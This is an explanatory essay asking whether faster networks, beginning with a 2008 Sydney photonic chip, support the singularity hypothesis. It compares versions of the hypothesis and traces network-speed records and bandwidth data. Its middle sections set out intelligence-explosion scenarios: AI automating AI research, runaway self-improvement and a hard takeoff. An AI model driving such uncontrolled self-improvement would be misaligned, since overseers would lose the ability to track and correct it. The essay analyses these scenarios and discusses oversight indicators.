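# Whether faster internet and other rapid technical gains are evidence for the singularity hypothesis

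## What the singularity hypothesis claims and what it predicts

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that technological progress will speed up so sharply that it breaks with all earlier experience. Some supporters expect this break to come from a general acceleration of technology that began long ago, and others from machines that can design better machines than people can. The idea dates from the 1950s. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science fiction writers developed it, and philosophers and economists have since tried to state it precisely enough to test.

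In 2008 a team at the University of Sydney announced a photonic chip, a thumbnail-sized circuit that uses light instead of electric current. *The Fastest Internet Ever*, a short Popular Science item about the chip, described the singularity as the theory that technology improves exponentially up to some unprecedented state. It said the Sydney scientists had "inadvertently demonstrated this theory" by making the Web 60 times faster.

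The argument that faster internet shows technology as a whole accelerating toward a singularity generalizes from one technology to all of them, and infers a rising rate of improvement from a high speed. It also treats several hypotheses as one. Whether faster internet is evidence for any of them depends on what each predicts will happen before the singularity.

### Level, growth rate and acceleration

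Suppose a network link carries 100 units of data a second, then 200 a year later, then 400, then 800. Each of these numbers is a level. The growth rate is the percentage by which the level rises in a year, and here it stays at 100%. This is exponential growth, in which the yearly additions get larger but the doubling time stays the same. If the link instead went from 100 to 150 to 300 to 900, its growth rate would rise from 50% to 100% to 200%. This rise in the growth rate is acceleration. A link that went from 100 to 200 to 300 to 400 would also get faster every year, but its growth rate would fall from 100% to 50% to 33%.

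The headline's 60-fold gain, from 100 units to 6,000, is a change in level. Two levels and the time between them give one growth rate. To find out whether the growth rate has risen, we also need the rate from an earlier period, which requires at least three dated levels. If a link's speed already doubled every year, a 60-fold gain would take slightly less than six years of ordinary growth.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "rate". The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) distinguishes relative growth from absolute growth. In relative terms, a step from 1 to 2 equals a step from 2 to 4, because both are doublings. In absolute terms, it equals a step from 2 to 3, because both add 1. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but is constant in relative terms, which is how growth rates are usually measured. If "singularity" meant only steady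 exponential improvement, any technology with a constant doubling time would demonstrate it, and no year would stand out as a break with the years before.

A gain in one device, metric or field is a local improvement, whereas general acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress across most technologies, or in their combined effect. Growth in network speeds could rise from 50% a year to 100% while batteries, drugs and steelmaking kept improving at their previous rates. General acceleration could also happen without any spectacular new device. If hundreds of technologies each went from improving by 3% a year to improving by 4%, the combined effect would be large.

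### How the term acquired several meanings

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) traces the word "singularity" to a conversation between Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, which Ulam later recalled in print. Von Neumann said that the ever accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge remarks that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect.

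According to the philosopher David Chalmers's paper *The Singularity* (2010), Vinge introduced the term in its present use in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge's 1993 paper and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized it. By 2010, people used the term loosely for any ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly for a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers chose a moderate sense, in which intelligent machines design even more intelligent machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

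The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already sorted the discussion into three schools, and he gave each a core claim and a strong claim:

- Accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up (core). It follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so that we can date future inventions with fair precision (strong).
- The event horizon, which he associates with Vinge. Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and so make the future different in kind (core). Nobody less intelligent than the new minds can predict what they will do (strong).
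- The intelligence explosion, which he associates with the statistician I. J. Good. Minds smarter than ours could improve minds further, which closes a loop (core). Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs away (strong).

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims on this list support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI has denied both that the future is unpredictable and that progress will outpace the old curve. A smooth curve of improvement therefore cannot be evidence for "the singularity" in general. If the curve continued unbroken after machines became smarter than humans, it would support the strong form of accelerating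 change and count against the strong form of the intelligence explosion.

### Accelerating change

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, defines the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He argues that progress speeds up because each stage of technology produces methods used to build the next. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more money and effort, which adds a second layer of growth. In his account, any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, but another replaces it and exponential growth continues.

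Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress in 2001 was doubling every decade, and concludes that the world would see a century's worth of progress, at the 2001 pace, in 25 years. The figure follows if we count the first decade at double the 2001 speed, the second at four times and the next five years at eight times, which gives 20, 40 and 40 years' worth of progress. If the speed of progress doubles every ten years, the total grows, in the long run, at a constant rate of about 7% a year, which is exponential growth with no acceleration in the growth rate. Kurzweil also makes the stronger claim that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so that doubling times shrink. He calls this "double" exponential growth, and it is the only part of his account that involves acceleration in the relative sense.

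Even then, Kurzweil says, growth rates remain finite, and the rupture exists from the limited viewpoint of present-day people. In a later article, *Reinventing humanity*, he describes the Singularity as a future period, not a moment. Although this makes its start hard to date, the hypothesis makes clear predictions about what should come before it. Growth rates should rise over decades in many unrelated technologies, and new methods should arrive as old ones run out.

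Faster internet bears directly on this version. The singularity page at LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, lists Internet speed among the accelerating-change school's clear examples, along with Moore's law, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. One chip is a single data point in one of those trends. It best fits Kurzweil's account of new methods replacing exhausted ones, since Popular Science presented the chip as a way around outdated electronics that held back optical fibres. But Kurzweil says such a method allows exponential growth to continue, so a rise in the growth rate would have to be shown separately.

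### The limit of prediction

Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he writes, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He calls the event a singularity because existing models stop working there, much as physicists' rules change inside a black hole. In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) adds that the mathematical analogy is to a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there needs to become infinite.

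Vernor Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that user and machine count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the brain. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. As signs of its approach, he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, eventually causing the true technological unemployment that had long been predicted. He also expected ideas to spread faster. He thought the time a radical idea needed to become commonplace had already dropped from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

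Vinge's version of the hypothesis gives networks the largest role. He regarded every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on as in some sense a gain over natural intelligence. He thought that progress on the worldwide Internet was the fastest of the projects he listed and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He counted bandwidth, connectivity, archive size and computer speed among the quantities whose growth mattered. A chip that multiplied the speed of the Internet by 60 would be an advance along one of his routes to the Singularity.

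However, progress along a route to the singularity is only weak evidence that the singularity will come, as Vinge's own account of how it could fail shows. In 1993 he imagined a world in which engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. Performance curves would level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful hardware and perhaps "awesome" digital signal processing, but nothing would ever wake up. His 2005 slides contain a similar, half-joking law: the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed, bandwidth and memory. Under that law, each 60-fold gain in bandwidth adds the same amount of effectiveness. Fast networks are therefore equally consistent with the singularity coming or failing to come. Better signs of failure, from Vinge's list, would be large software projects collapsing and demand for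 hardware falling behind Moore's law.

He also considered a "hard takeoff", a transition that might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. In that case, observers would find little or no evidence of it beforehand.

### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. People would then not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine. Good did not mention the speed of other technologies in this argument.

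Chalmers states the argument for the singularity as explicit premises. He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. He adds to each the condition that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate effort prevents it. An opponent has to reject one of the premises or deny that intelligence can be compared between systems at all.

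The "speed explosion" is a companion argument to the intelligence explosion. Chalmers quotes an early version by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once the designers are machines, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits would stop the series at some point. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent, and he stipulates that a gain in speed with no other relevant change does not count as a gain in intelligence. He also considers hardware trends a poor guide to when AI will arrive, because he thinks the main bottleneck is software.

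A faster network therefore has almost no bearing on Good's hypothesis. It might bring the first step a little closer by helping human researchers share data or letting many computers work on one problem. The relevant evidence would be signs that machines are becoming able to design machines.

Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, gives the most exact definition. Following earlier work, he defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He focuses on the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. He also requires the growth to last until those agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, because many quantities grow fast for a time and then slow down. The Sydney chip concerns a different quantity from the intelligence of such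 agents.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer recent critics with a more modest definition of the hypothesis: a period of rapid technological progress will occur after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. They distinguish a strong version, which needs demanding growth assumptions of the kind Thorstad describes, from a weak version, which they consider easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

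### The economic version

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) describes the singularity as rapid growth in computation and artificial intelligence crossing some boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply. He warns that rapid gains in information technology have "no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth". This holds even for computing as a whole, although he estimates that the cost of a standard calculation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012. A phone's output cannot replace food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

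Whether rapid productivity growth in one sector speeds up the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers or producers replace one thing with another as relative prices change. Nordhaus illustrates this with an information sector, where productivity grows very fast, and a handicrafts sector, where it hardly grows. Information becomes steadily cheaper relative to handicrafts. If the elasticity is above one, spending shifts toward information, and growth in total consumption approaches the information sector's fast rate. If it is below one, handicrafts absorb a growing share of spending, and total growth falls toward the handicrafts rate. The same reasoning applies to production, where growth depends on how readily firms can replace labour and other conventional inputs with information capital.

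In one of Nordhaus's simulations, economic growth keeps accelerating although the rate of innovation never changes. The economist Robin Hanson summarises its assumptions in *Failed Singularity Model*: labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises as output accelerates. An economic singularity could therefore arrive without any acceleration in technology. Its early signs would be rising productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Nordhaus looked for such signs in American data and concluded that the singularity was not near. Faster internet would be evidence for this kind of singularity only once its effects appeared in those figures.

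| Version | What we should observe beforehand | What would count against it | Bearing of a faster network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Growth rates rising in many unrelated technologies; new methods replacing exhausted ones | Steady or falling growth rates across technologies | Direct but small: one entry in one series |
| Limit of prediction | Automation of higher-level work; faster spread of ideas; possibly nothing, in a hard takeoff | Hardware curves levelling off; large software projects failing | A step along one route, but expected in the failure scenario too |
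| Intelligence explosion | Machines doing a growing part of AI research, and AI improving faster as a result | Extensive automation of AI research with no gain in pace | Almost none |
| Economic singularity | Rising productivity growth; rising capital share of income | Slowing productivity growth; a flat capital share | None until it affects output |

### An explosion without general acceleration

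An intelligence explosion could begin while most technology advanced at its usual pace or even slowed down. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip technology, and better chip production. In a "software" explosion, AI's improvements to software are enough by themselves. Forethought expects that AI will probably take over this loop first. The software loop also has the shortest time lags, those of training new models, while chip production has the longest, those of building new factories. If the software loop proved too weak, software and chip technology together could still produce an explosion. A photonic chip might contribute to that if AI systems had designed it, but people designed the one in Sydney.

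The loop needs a careful definition because almost any useful technology helps to improve itself a little. Engineers use the Internet, for example, to design better network equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects that some definitions of "recursive self-improvement" would cover nearly every technology since the dawn of humanity. It instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are sufficient to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. It adds that the loop could be strong without speeding up AI's effects on the rest of the world, since those effects may depend on broader abilities. In that case, ordinary technologies and the wider economy could look unremarkable even after the loop had started.

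Supporters of this version look for correspondingly specific signs. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from September 2026, describes such an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Its main evidence is Anthropic's own report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The paper recommends that governments require AI companies to disclose such indicators. According to a Greek news report on the proposal, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), these would include the share of research that AI performs, the pace of progress, the division of research spending and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. All of these could change without any increase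 in network speeds.

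## The 2008 chip and the record of network speeds

The Sydney team presented its chip in July 2008 at the Opto-Electronics and Communications Conference. The team, based at the Centre for Ultrahigh-bandwidth Devices for Optical Systems (CUDOS), worked with researchers from the Australian National University and the Technical University of Denmark. According to domain-b's *Breaking the internet's glass ceiling* (2008), the team finished the work in four years, a year ahead of its deadline. Whether the chip was a sign of accelerating technology depends on what it could do that earlier devices could not, and on how fast networks were already improving.

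### What the chip did

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of light. At 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second, or 10 Gbit/s, each bit has a time slot of 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A laser pulse can be much shorter, which leaves most of the slot empty. In optical time-division multiplexing, engineers delay several streams of data by slightly different amounts so that the pulses of one fit into the gaps of another. Combining 64 streams of 10 Gbit/s this way produces a single signal of 640 Gbit/s, with a new bit every 1.6 picoseconds.

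The receiver has to take the streams apart again, and electronics are too slow for the job. Conventional photodetectors work only up to about 40 Gbit/s, as Physics Today's *De-Multiplexing to the Max* (2009) reported. Xu, Galili and colleagues (2008), in *Error-free 640 Gbit/s demultiplexing using a chalcogenide planar waveguide chip*, separated the streams with light alone. Their device was a waveguide, a narrow track that confines light, 5 cm long and made of chalcogenide glass (here a compound of arsenic and sulphur). Vo, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Photonic chip based transmitter optimization and receiver demultiplexing*, explain the method in more detail for a later version of the chip:

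1. A laser sends control pulses into the waveguide along with the data signal. There are 10 billion control pulses a second, which for a 640 Gbit/s signal means one for every 64 bits.
2. The operator adjusts the delay of the control pulses until each one coincides with a pulse from the chosen stream.
3. Where a control pulse and a data pulse overlap, their intensity briefly changes the speed of light in the glass, and the interaction creates light at a new wavelength. Physicists call this four-wave mixing. The frequency of the new light is twice that of the control pulse minus that of the data pulse. Because the glass responds almost instantly, the neighbouring data pulses create no such light.
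4. A filter removes everything except the new wavelength. What remains is a copy of one 10 Gbit/s stream, slow enough for an ordinary photodetector.

*Breakthrough switching speed with an all-optical chalcogenide glass chip* (Galili, Xu and colleagues, 2009) reported that the separation worked without errors and with an average power penalty of 2 decibels, meaning the receiver needed about 1.6 times as much optical power to read the data equally well. The operator could pick out any of the 64 streams by changing the delay, but only one at a time. The Register's *Terabit Ethernet possibilities* pointed out that a working receiver would need a chip with a separate waveguide for each stream.

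The chip solved the problem of reading a 640 Gbit/s signal that already existed. It did not increase the amount of data sent through the fibre.

### How this became "60 times faster"

The announcement compared the chip with the existing networks of Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, but did not explain the number 60. Its most likely origin is the ratio of the combined signal to a single stream, 640 to 10 Gbit/s, which is 64. Another number in the announcement supports this inference. Ben Eggleton, the director of CUDOS, spoke of networks "potentially up to 100 times faster", and the group's next goal was one terabit (1,000 gigabits) a second, which is 100 streams of 10 Gbit/s.

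If the inference is right, the number depends on which network speed is used for comparison. A speed of 640 Gbit/s would have been 16 times faster than the 40 Gbit/s lines that some long-distance networks already used, but 6.4 times faster than the 100 Gbit/s that Bell Labs and Verizon had shown on a live link in Florida in 2007, as described in IEEE ComSoc's *2016 OCP Summit* (2016).

The reporting also contained an arithmetic error. domain-b quotes Eggleton as saying that the switch takes one picosecond to change tracks and so turns on and off about one million times a second. Popular Science repeated the figure. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, so a switch that fast could change a trillion times a second. At a million changes a second, the chip could not have kept up with even one of the 64 streams, which takes 10 billion control pulses a second.

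A more serious confusion was about which part of the Internet would get faster. The chip was for backbone links, the high-capacity fibres that connect cities and countries and carry many users' traffic at once. A household's speed depends on every link between it and the website, and the slowest is often the connection to the home. Popular Science told its readers to say goodbye to slow downloads and wondered what Comcast, an American home Internet provider, would charge. Richard Chirgwin, who was about to broadcast an interview with Eggleton, liked the science but complained about such coverage on a mailing list within days of the announcement. *faster network* (Chirgwin 2008) asks whether any journalist could learn to distinguish the "big pipe" backbone from the consumer Internet.

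### The laboratory frontier in 2008

In 1998, ten years before the Sydney announcement, researchers in Japan sent a 640 Gbit/s signal through 60 km of fibre and used a loop of special optical fibre to separate it into 10 Gbit/s streams. Two years later, a Japanese group doubled the rate. *Ultrahigh-Speed OTDM Transmission beyond 1 Tera Bit-Per-Second Using a Femtosecond Pulse Train* (Nakazawa, Yamamoto and Tamura, 2002) describes sending 1.28 Tbit/s over 70 km and recovering all 128 streams of 10 Gbit/s. The pulses lasted 380 femtoseconds (thousandths of a picosecond) and broadened by only 20 femtoseconds along the fibre.

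The Sydney chip therefore ran at half the rate of an experiment from 2000. Vo and colleagues list later records for a single wavelength of light of 2.56 Tbit/s in 2006 and 5.1 Tbit/s in 2009. The record rose eightfold from 640 Gbit/s in 1998 to 5.1 Tbit/s in 2009, or about 21% a year. The three doublings took two, six and three years, so the doubling time did not shorten steadily in this short series.

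The 2008 chip was new because of its size. According to Physics Today, the older approach used about 50 metres of fibre and was somewhat unstable, whereas the new waveguide was a thousand times shorter and worked stably. A device of a few centimetres can share a chip with other components, and the researchers considered this reduction the critical step towards chips that handle many channels. The advance in size was only partial, because small devices could already do part of the job. *All-optical demultiplexing of 640 to 40 Gbits/s using filtered chirp*, by Tangdiongga, Liu and colleagues, describes using a semiconductor amplifier to separate a 640 Gbit/s signal into streams of 40 Gbit/s. Vo and colleagues objected that such amplifiers lose signal quality at high bit rates because electrons in the semiconductor take time to recover after each pulse, a problem that glass does not have.

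The chip did improve quickly compared with its own earlier versions. Pelusi, Taeed and colleagues (2007), in *160 Gb/s optical time-division demultiplexing by four-wave mixing*, presented a 5 cm version in September 2007. Ten months later the rate had quadrupled to 640 Gbit/s, and by early 2010 it had doubled again to 1.28 Tbit/s, so growth was very fast but already slowing. A new kind of device can improve quickly while it catches up with older, bulkier equipment, and its growth rate during that period is a poor guide to the growth rate of the field.

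### What carried networks forward instead

The 2010 version of the chip was 7 cm long. It had a power penalty of less than half a decibel, and a similar waveguide at the transmitter monitored signal quality. Vo and colleagues presented the results as evidence that this kind of processing was feasible. The 2009 journal paper, *Breakthrough switching speed with an all-optical chalcogenide glass chip*, has 130 citations in the Scopus database. The Register had predicted that commercial use, if it came at all, was many years away, and the chip appears never to have entered commercial service.

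Vo and colleagues argued that processing a trillion pulses a second required all-optical methods because electronics could not keep up. Commercial networks avoided the problem by sending far fewer pulses and putting more bits into each. Light can vibrate in two perpendicular directions, called polarizations, and a transmitter can vary its strength and phase (the position of its peaks and troughs) in both at once. The receiver detects these variations by combining the incoming light with light from its own laser, a method called coherent detection. A microchip then turns the result into numbers and corrects the distortions by calculation.

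Peter Winzer of Bell Labs described this change in Optics & Photonics News in 2015. Researchers had worked on coherent detection in the 1980s and dropped it in the early 1990s, when optical amplifiers made it unnecessary. They returned to it in the 2000s because digital electronics had become fast enough to do the calculations. Most 100 Gbit/s equipment combined four electrical signals of about 30 Gbit/s each, including the extra bits for error correction, so no single circuit had to run at 100 Gbit/s. Popular Science had blamed outdated electronics for holding fibres back, and networks became faster through better electronics together with these methods.

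By 2015, commercial systems sent about 100 wavelengths through one fibre at up to 200 Gbit/s each, for a total of about 20 Tbit/s. In March 2026, researchers at the Japanese company NTT reported sending 92 wavelengths over 2,000 km at an average of more than 1 Tbit/s each. GlobeNewswire's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* (2026) gives their signalling rate as about 200 billion symbols a second, so each symbol carried at least five bits. Mediasat's *Chinese engineers push fiber to 3.2 Pbps on commercial hardware* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China's state-owned CICT group used modules that carried 1.2 Tbit/s per channel, on hardware that meets commercial standards.

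One wavelength can now carry more than 100 times as much as one of the 10 Gbit/s streams in the Sydney experiment. In that sense, the promised hundredfold gain arrived after 18 years, through a different technology. The industry standardized 100 Gbit/s links in 2010, so the increase to 1.2 Tbit/s in 2026 represents growth of about 17% a year. Winzer put the historical growth of commercial line rates, the bit rates that networks send on one wavelength, at 20% a year. By these figures, line rates have improved steadily, at a rate similar to or slightly lower than the historical one.

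### A 64-fold gain without acceleration

A quantity that grows by a constant fraction *g* every year takes ln 64 / ln(1 + *g*) years to grow 64-fold, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 10 years at 50% a year and about 23 years at 20% a year. A network that became 64 times faster over either period would show no acceleration.

Both rates are realistic. Winzer's figure for commercial line rates is 20%. The 50% rate comes from Nielsen's law, a rule of thumb that the web usability expert Jakob Nielsen proposed in 1998 for the annual growth in high-end home users' connection speeds.

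The same formula can express a sudden jump as a number of years of ordinary progress. If commercial line rates had risen 64-fold overnight in 2008, the jump would have equaled about 23 years of growth at 20%. That would have been remarkable, but not a lasting acceleration unless growth had also been faster afterwards. The 2008 chip did not raise commercial line rates or the laboratory record, since other groups had reached the same rate in the laboratory ten years earlier.

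### Telecommunications since 1840

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has looked for jumps of this kind in many technologies. Its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) covers three series. Two track the bandwidth–distance product, which is the number of bits a link carries each second multiplied by the distance it can carry them. Engineers can often trade speed for distance, so the product is a fairer measure of a system than speed alone. The first of these series covers all telecommunications from 1840 to 2015, and the second covers only optical fibre from 1975 to 2000. The third series tracks the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of previous progress in any of them.

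The arrival of optical fibre is the nearest candidate for a sudden jump. If progress before fibre was exponential at a constant rate, the data show a jump worth 27 years of progress. AI Impacts rejects this reading, partly because the data leave out small improvements to each kind of system. It compared the best coaxial cable of the time with the first commercial fibre and found that they probably differed by no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress at the 11% annual rate at the time.

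A table of old telephone systems in a later review by Winzer in Chinese Optics Letters allows an independent check. A coaxial cable of 1974 carried the equivalent of 13.8 Gbit/s between repeaters 1.5 km apart. A fibre cable of 1977 carried up to 6.4 Gbit/s, less than half as much, but its repeaters were 6.5 km apart. Capacity multiplied by distance was about 21 Gbit/s·km for the coaxial cable and 42 Gbit/s·km for the fibre cable, again a factor of two. The fibre cable was also much thinner and more than 50 times lighter per metre. The switch to fibre eventually transformed the industry, but it began with an ordinary-sized gain in performance.

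The longest of AI Impacts' series, which covers 1840 to 2015, is evidence that growth in this field accelerated over that period rather than continuing at a constant rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but these data curve upwards and become roughly straight only when the logarithm is taken twice. This pattern fits the double exponential growth of Kurzweil's stronger claim.

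It is less clear that the rise was continuous. Govind Agrawal, who compiled the data, divided them into two periods, each with its own constant growth rate, which implies that the growth rate rose only once. The series has few points, roughly one for each major type of system, and AI Impacts took them from a published chart with a tool for reading values off images. Under either interpretation, telecommunications improved faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but only a continuous rise would lead us to expect still faster growth after 2000.

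In the transatlantic series, which covers that later period, capacity grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001 and then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspects the cause was financial. During the dot-com boom, investors paid for far more cable than the traffic needed, and companies then had little reason to lay more. The Sydney team announced its chip in the middle of this stagnation.

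AI Impacts added a notice in January 2023 that the study contains errors it has not yet corrected. It thinks the errors probably do not affect the conclusion about jumps, but it gives no such assurance about the spurt and the stagnation. But other sources support the general pattern. Winzer writes that commercial systems doubled their capacity every year for about five years during the boom. He also reports that the total length of installed fibre grew 30% a year before 2000 and 15% a year afterwards.

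### Why growth in fibre capacity slowed

The capacity of a single fibre shows the same slowdown. Essiambre and Tkach (2012), in *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks*, found that it had increased 10,000-fold in the three decades since the first commercial systems, but only tenfold in the last of those decades. Average growth therefore fell from about 41% a year in the first twenty years, when capacity increased 1,000-fold, to about 26% a year in the next ten.

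Part of the reason is a limit from information theory. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a channel's maximum error-free data rate depends on its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it uses, and on how strong the signal is compared with the noise. The maximum rises in proportion to bandwidth but only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so engineers must square that ratio to double the data rate without more bandwidth. In a fibre, they cannot do this just by raising the power, because intense light distorts itself as it travels. The Sydney chip used the same effect that causes this distortion.

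The limit is severe. According to Winzer, doubling the data rate of a typical system by making the glass clearer would require a fibre that loses 0.0005 decibels of light per kilometre. The best fibres lose just under 0.15 decibels, about 300 times as much. Losses fell more than a thousandfold, to below 1 decibel per kilometre, by the mid-1970s, but by less than a factor of ten over the next four decades.

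This leaves two ways to carry more data. Engineers can use a wider range of wavelengths, which Winzer estimated in 2015 might raise capacity about fivefold. They can also add paths, either as separate fibres or as several cores within one fibre. He compared the situation to microprocessors around 2005, when manufacturers could no longer make a single processor run much faster and began to put several on one chip.

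Adding parallel paths can increase capacity without improving the technology. Two identical systems side by side carry twice as much data, but each bit costs as much and uses as much energy as before. Winzer therefore argued that parallel paths would bring the usual fall in costs only if they shared lasers, amplifiers and other components. A record for the capacity of one fibre does not show whether costs have fallen in this way.

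### The records of 2023–2026

The newest records come from both of these methods. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which holds several of them, raised the record for standard single-core fibre to 402 Tbit/s in 2024, 430 Tbit/s in 2025 and 450 Tbit/s in March 2026. NICT's *World Record* (2026) describes the 2026 experiment, which sent 1,273 wavelength channels through 39 km of existing fibre in London. It used 42.4 terahertz of bandwidth, more than four times as much as conventional commercial systems.

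These three dated speeds give annual growth rates of 7% for the first step and 5% for the second. The comparison slightly understates recent progress, because the earlier results used laboratory fibre, whereas the London fibre had splices, connectors and old repairs that weakened the signal. On the other hand, 450 Tbit/s is an estimate that assumes ideal error correction, not a measured flow of user data. Even allowing for the harder conditions, the gains are far below 50% or even 20% a year.

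Fibres with many paths have reached higher total speeds. In 2023 NICT sent 22.9 petabits (22,900 terabits) a second through 13 km of a fibre with 38 cores, each carrying light in three patterns, for 114 paths in all. NICT's *World Record Optical Fiber Transmission Capacity Doubles to 22.9 Petabits per Second* (2023) puts this at more than 1,000 times the data rate of deployed systems. The average was about 200 Tbit/s per path, less than half of what a single core of standard fibre has since carried. Information Age's *New internet speed record hits 430Tbps over fibre* notes that the fibres behind the petabit records are not yet in wide commercial use.

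CICT's record of October 2026 can be divided in the same way. The group sent 3.2 Pbit/s through 10.3 km of 24-core fibre. An engineer at its laboratory described this as 32 times the roughly 100 Tbit/s that a standard fibre carries in the two wavelength bands used commercially. The cores account for a factor of 24, and the remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from carrying more data in each core, with the help of a third wavelength band.

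The same group had reached 2.5 Pbit/s in March, so its record rose by 28% in about seven months. That is a rapid increase, but CICT's record is for equipment that processes the data in real time. Laboratories that record the signal and process it later had already reached 5.29 Pbit/s on similar fibre. As with the Sydney chip, the more practical equipment was catching up with an older result. TechRadar's *Chinese team claims astonishing new fiber transfer speed world record* adds that there is no deployment schedule, price or independent assessment, and that the record does not indicate what speeds households could receive.

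How large a record looks also depends on which earlier result it is compared with. In 2025 NICT and Sumitomo Electric sent 1.02 Pbit/s over 1,808 km through a 19-core fibre (NICT, *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance*, 2025). Jacobs's *Ultra-fast fiber sets global speed record* gives the capacity–distance product as 1,860 Pbit/s·km, 14 times the previous record for "standard fibers". The same article mentions an older experiment in which a four-core fibre carried 0.138 Pbit/s over 12,345 km, which works out to 1,700 Pbit/s·km. The 2025 result was about 9% higher than that.

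Laboratories have found a new method as single-core fibre approaches its limits, much as Kurzweil's account predicts. The records do not yet show that speeds have grown faster with the new method than with the old one. News reports are a poor way to compare the two, because they leave out the years in which nobody breaks a record.

### Bandwidth in use

The capacity that networks actually provide is easier to follow over time. TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm, has tracked the total capacity of international Internet links for many years. Its figures for 2008 to 2012 appear in Cablefax's *Bad News, Good News for Global Internet Capacity*, those for 2022 in Data Centre Solutions' *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*, and the latest in Brodsky's *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (2026).

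| Year | Growth over the year | Total international Internet bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 68% | not given |
| 2012 | 40% | 77 Tbit/s |
| 2022 | 28% | 997 Tbit/s |
| 2026 | 23% | 2,259 Tbit/s |

International bandwidth rose 29-fold between 2012 and 2026, while its growth rate fell by nearly half. The world added more bandwidth in 2026 alone than it had in total in 2012, but percentage growth that year was the lowest in the table. If growth continues at 23%, the total will reach 64 times its 2012 level in about 2030, after 18 years.

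There is a large gap between this series and the laboratory records. CICT's single fibre carried more data per second than all the world's international Internet links combined could carry. If laboratory records soon led to comparable gains in service, bandwidth in use should have grown much faster than it did.

Demand has to be considered alongside technology in explaining the slowdown, because companies install the capacity that they expect to sell. Traffic between countries grew by 24% a year from 2022 to 2026, almost exactly as fast as bandwidth, so demand may have determined how fast bandwidth grew. In 2012 Essiambre and Tkach calculated that, at the growth rate of the time, network traffic would increase another 100-fold within a decade and exceed the capacity of fibres. International bandwidth grew only 13-fold from 2012 to 2022. The two measures are not the same, but the difference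 is large enough to suggest that growth in demand slowed as well.

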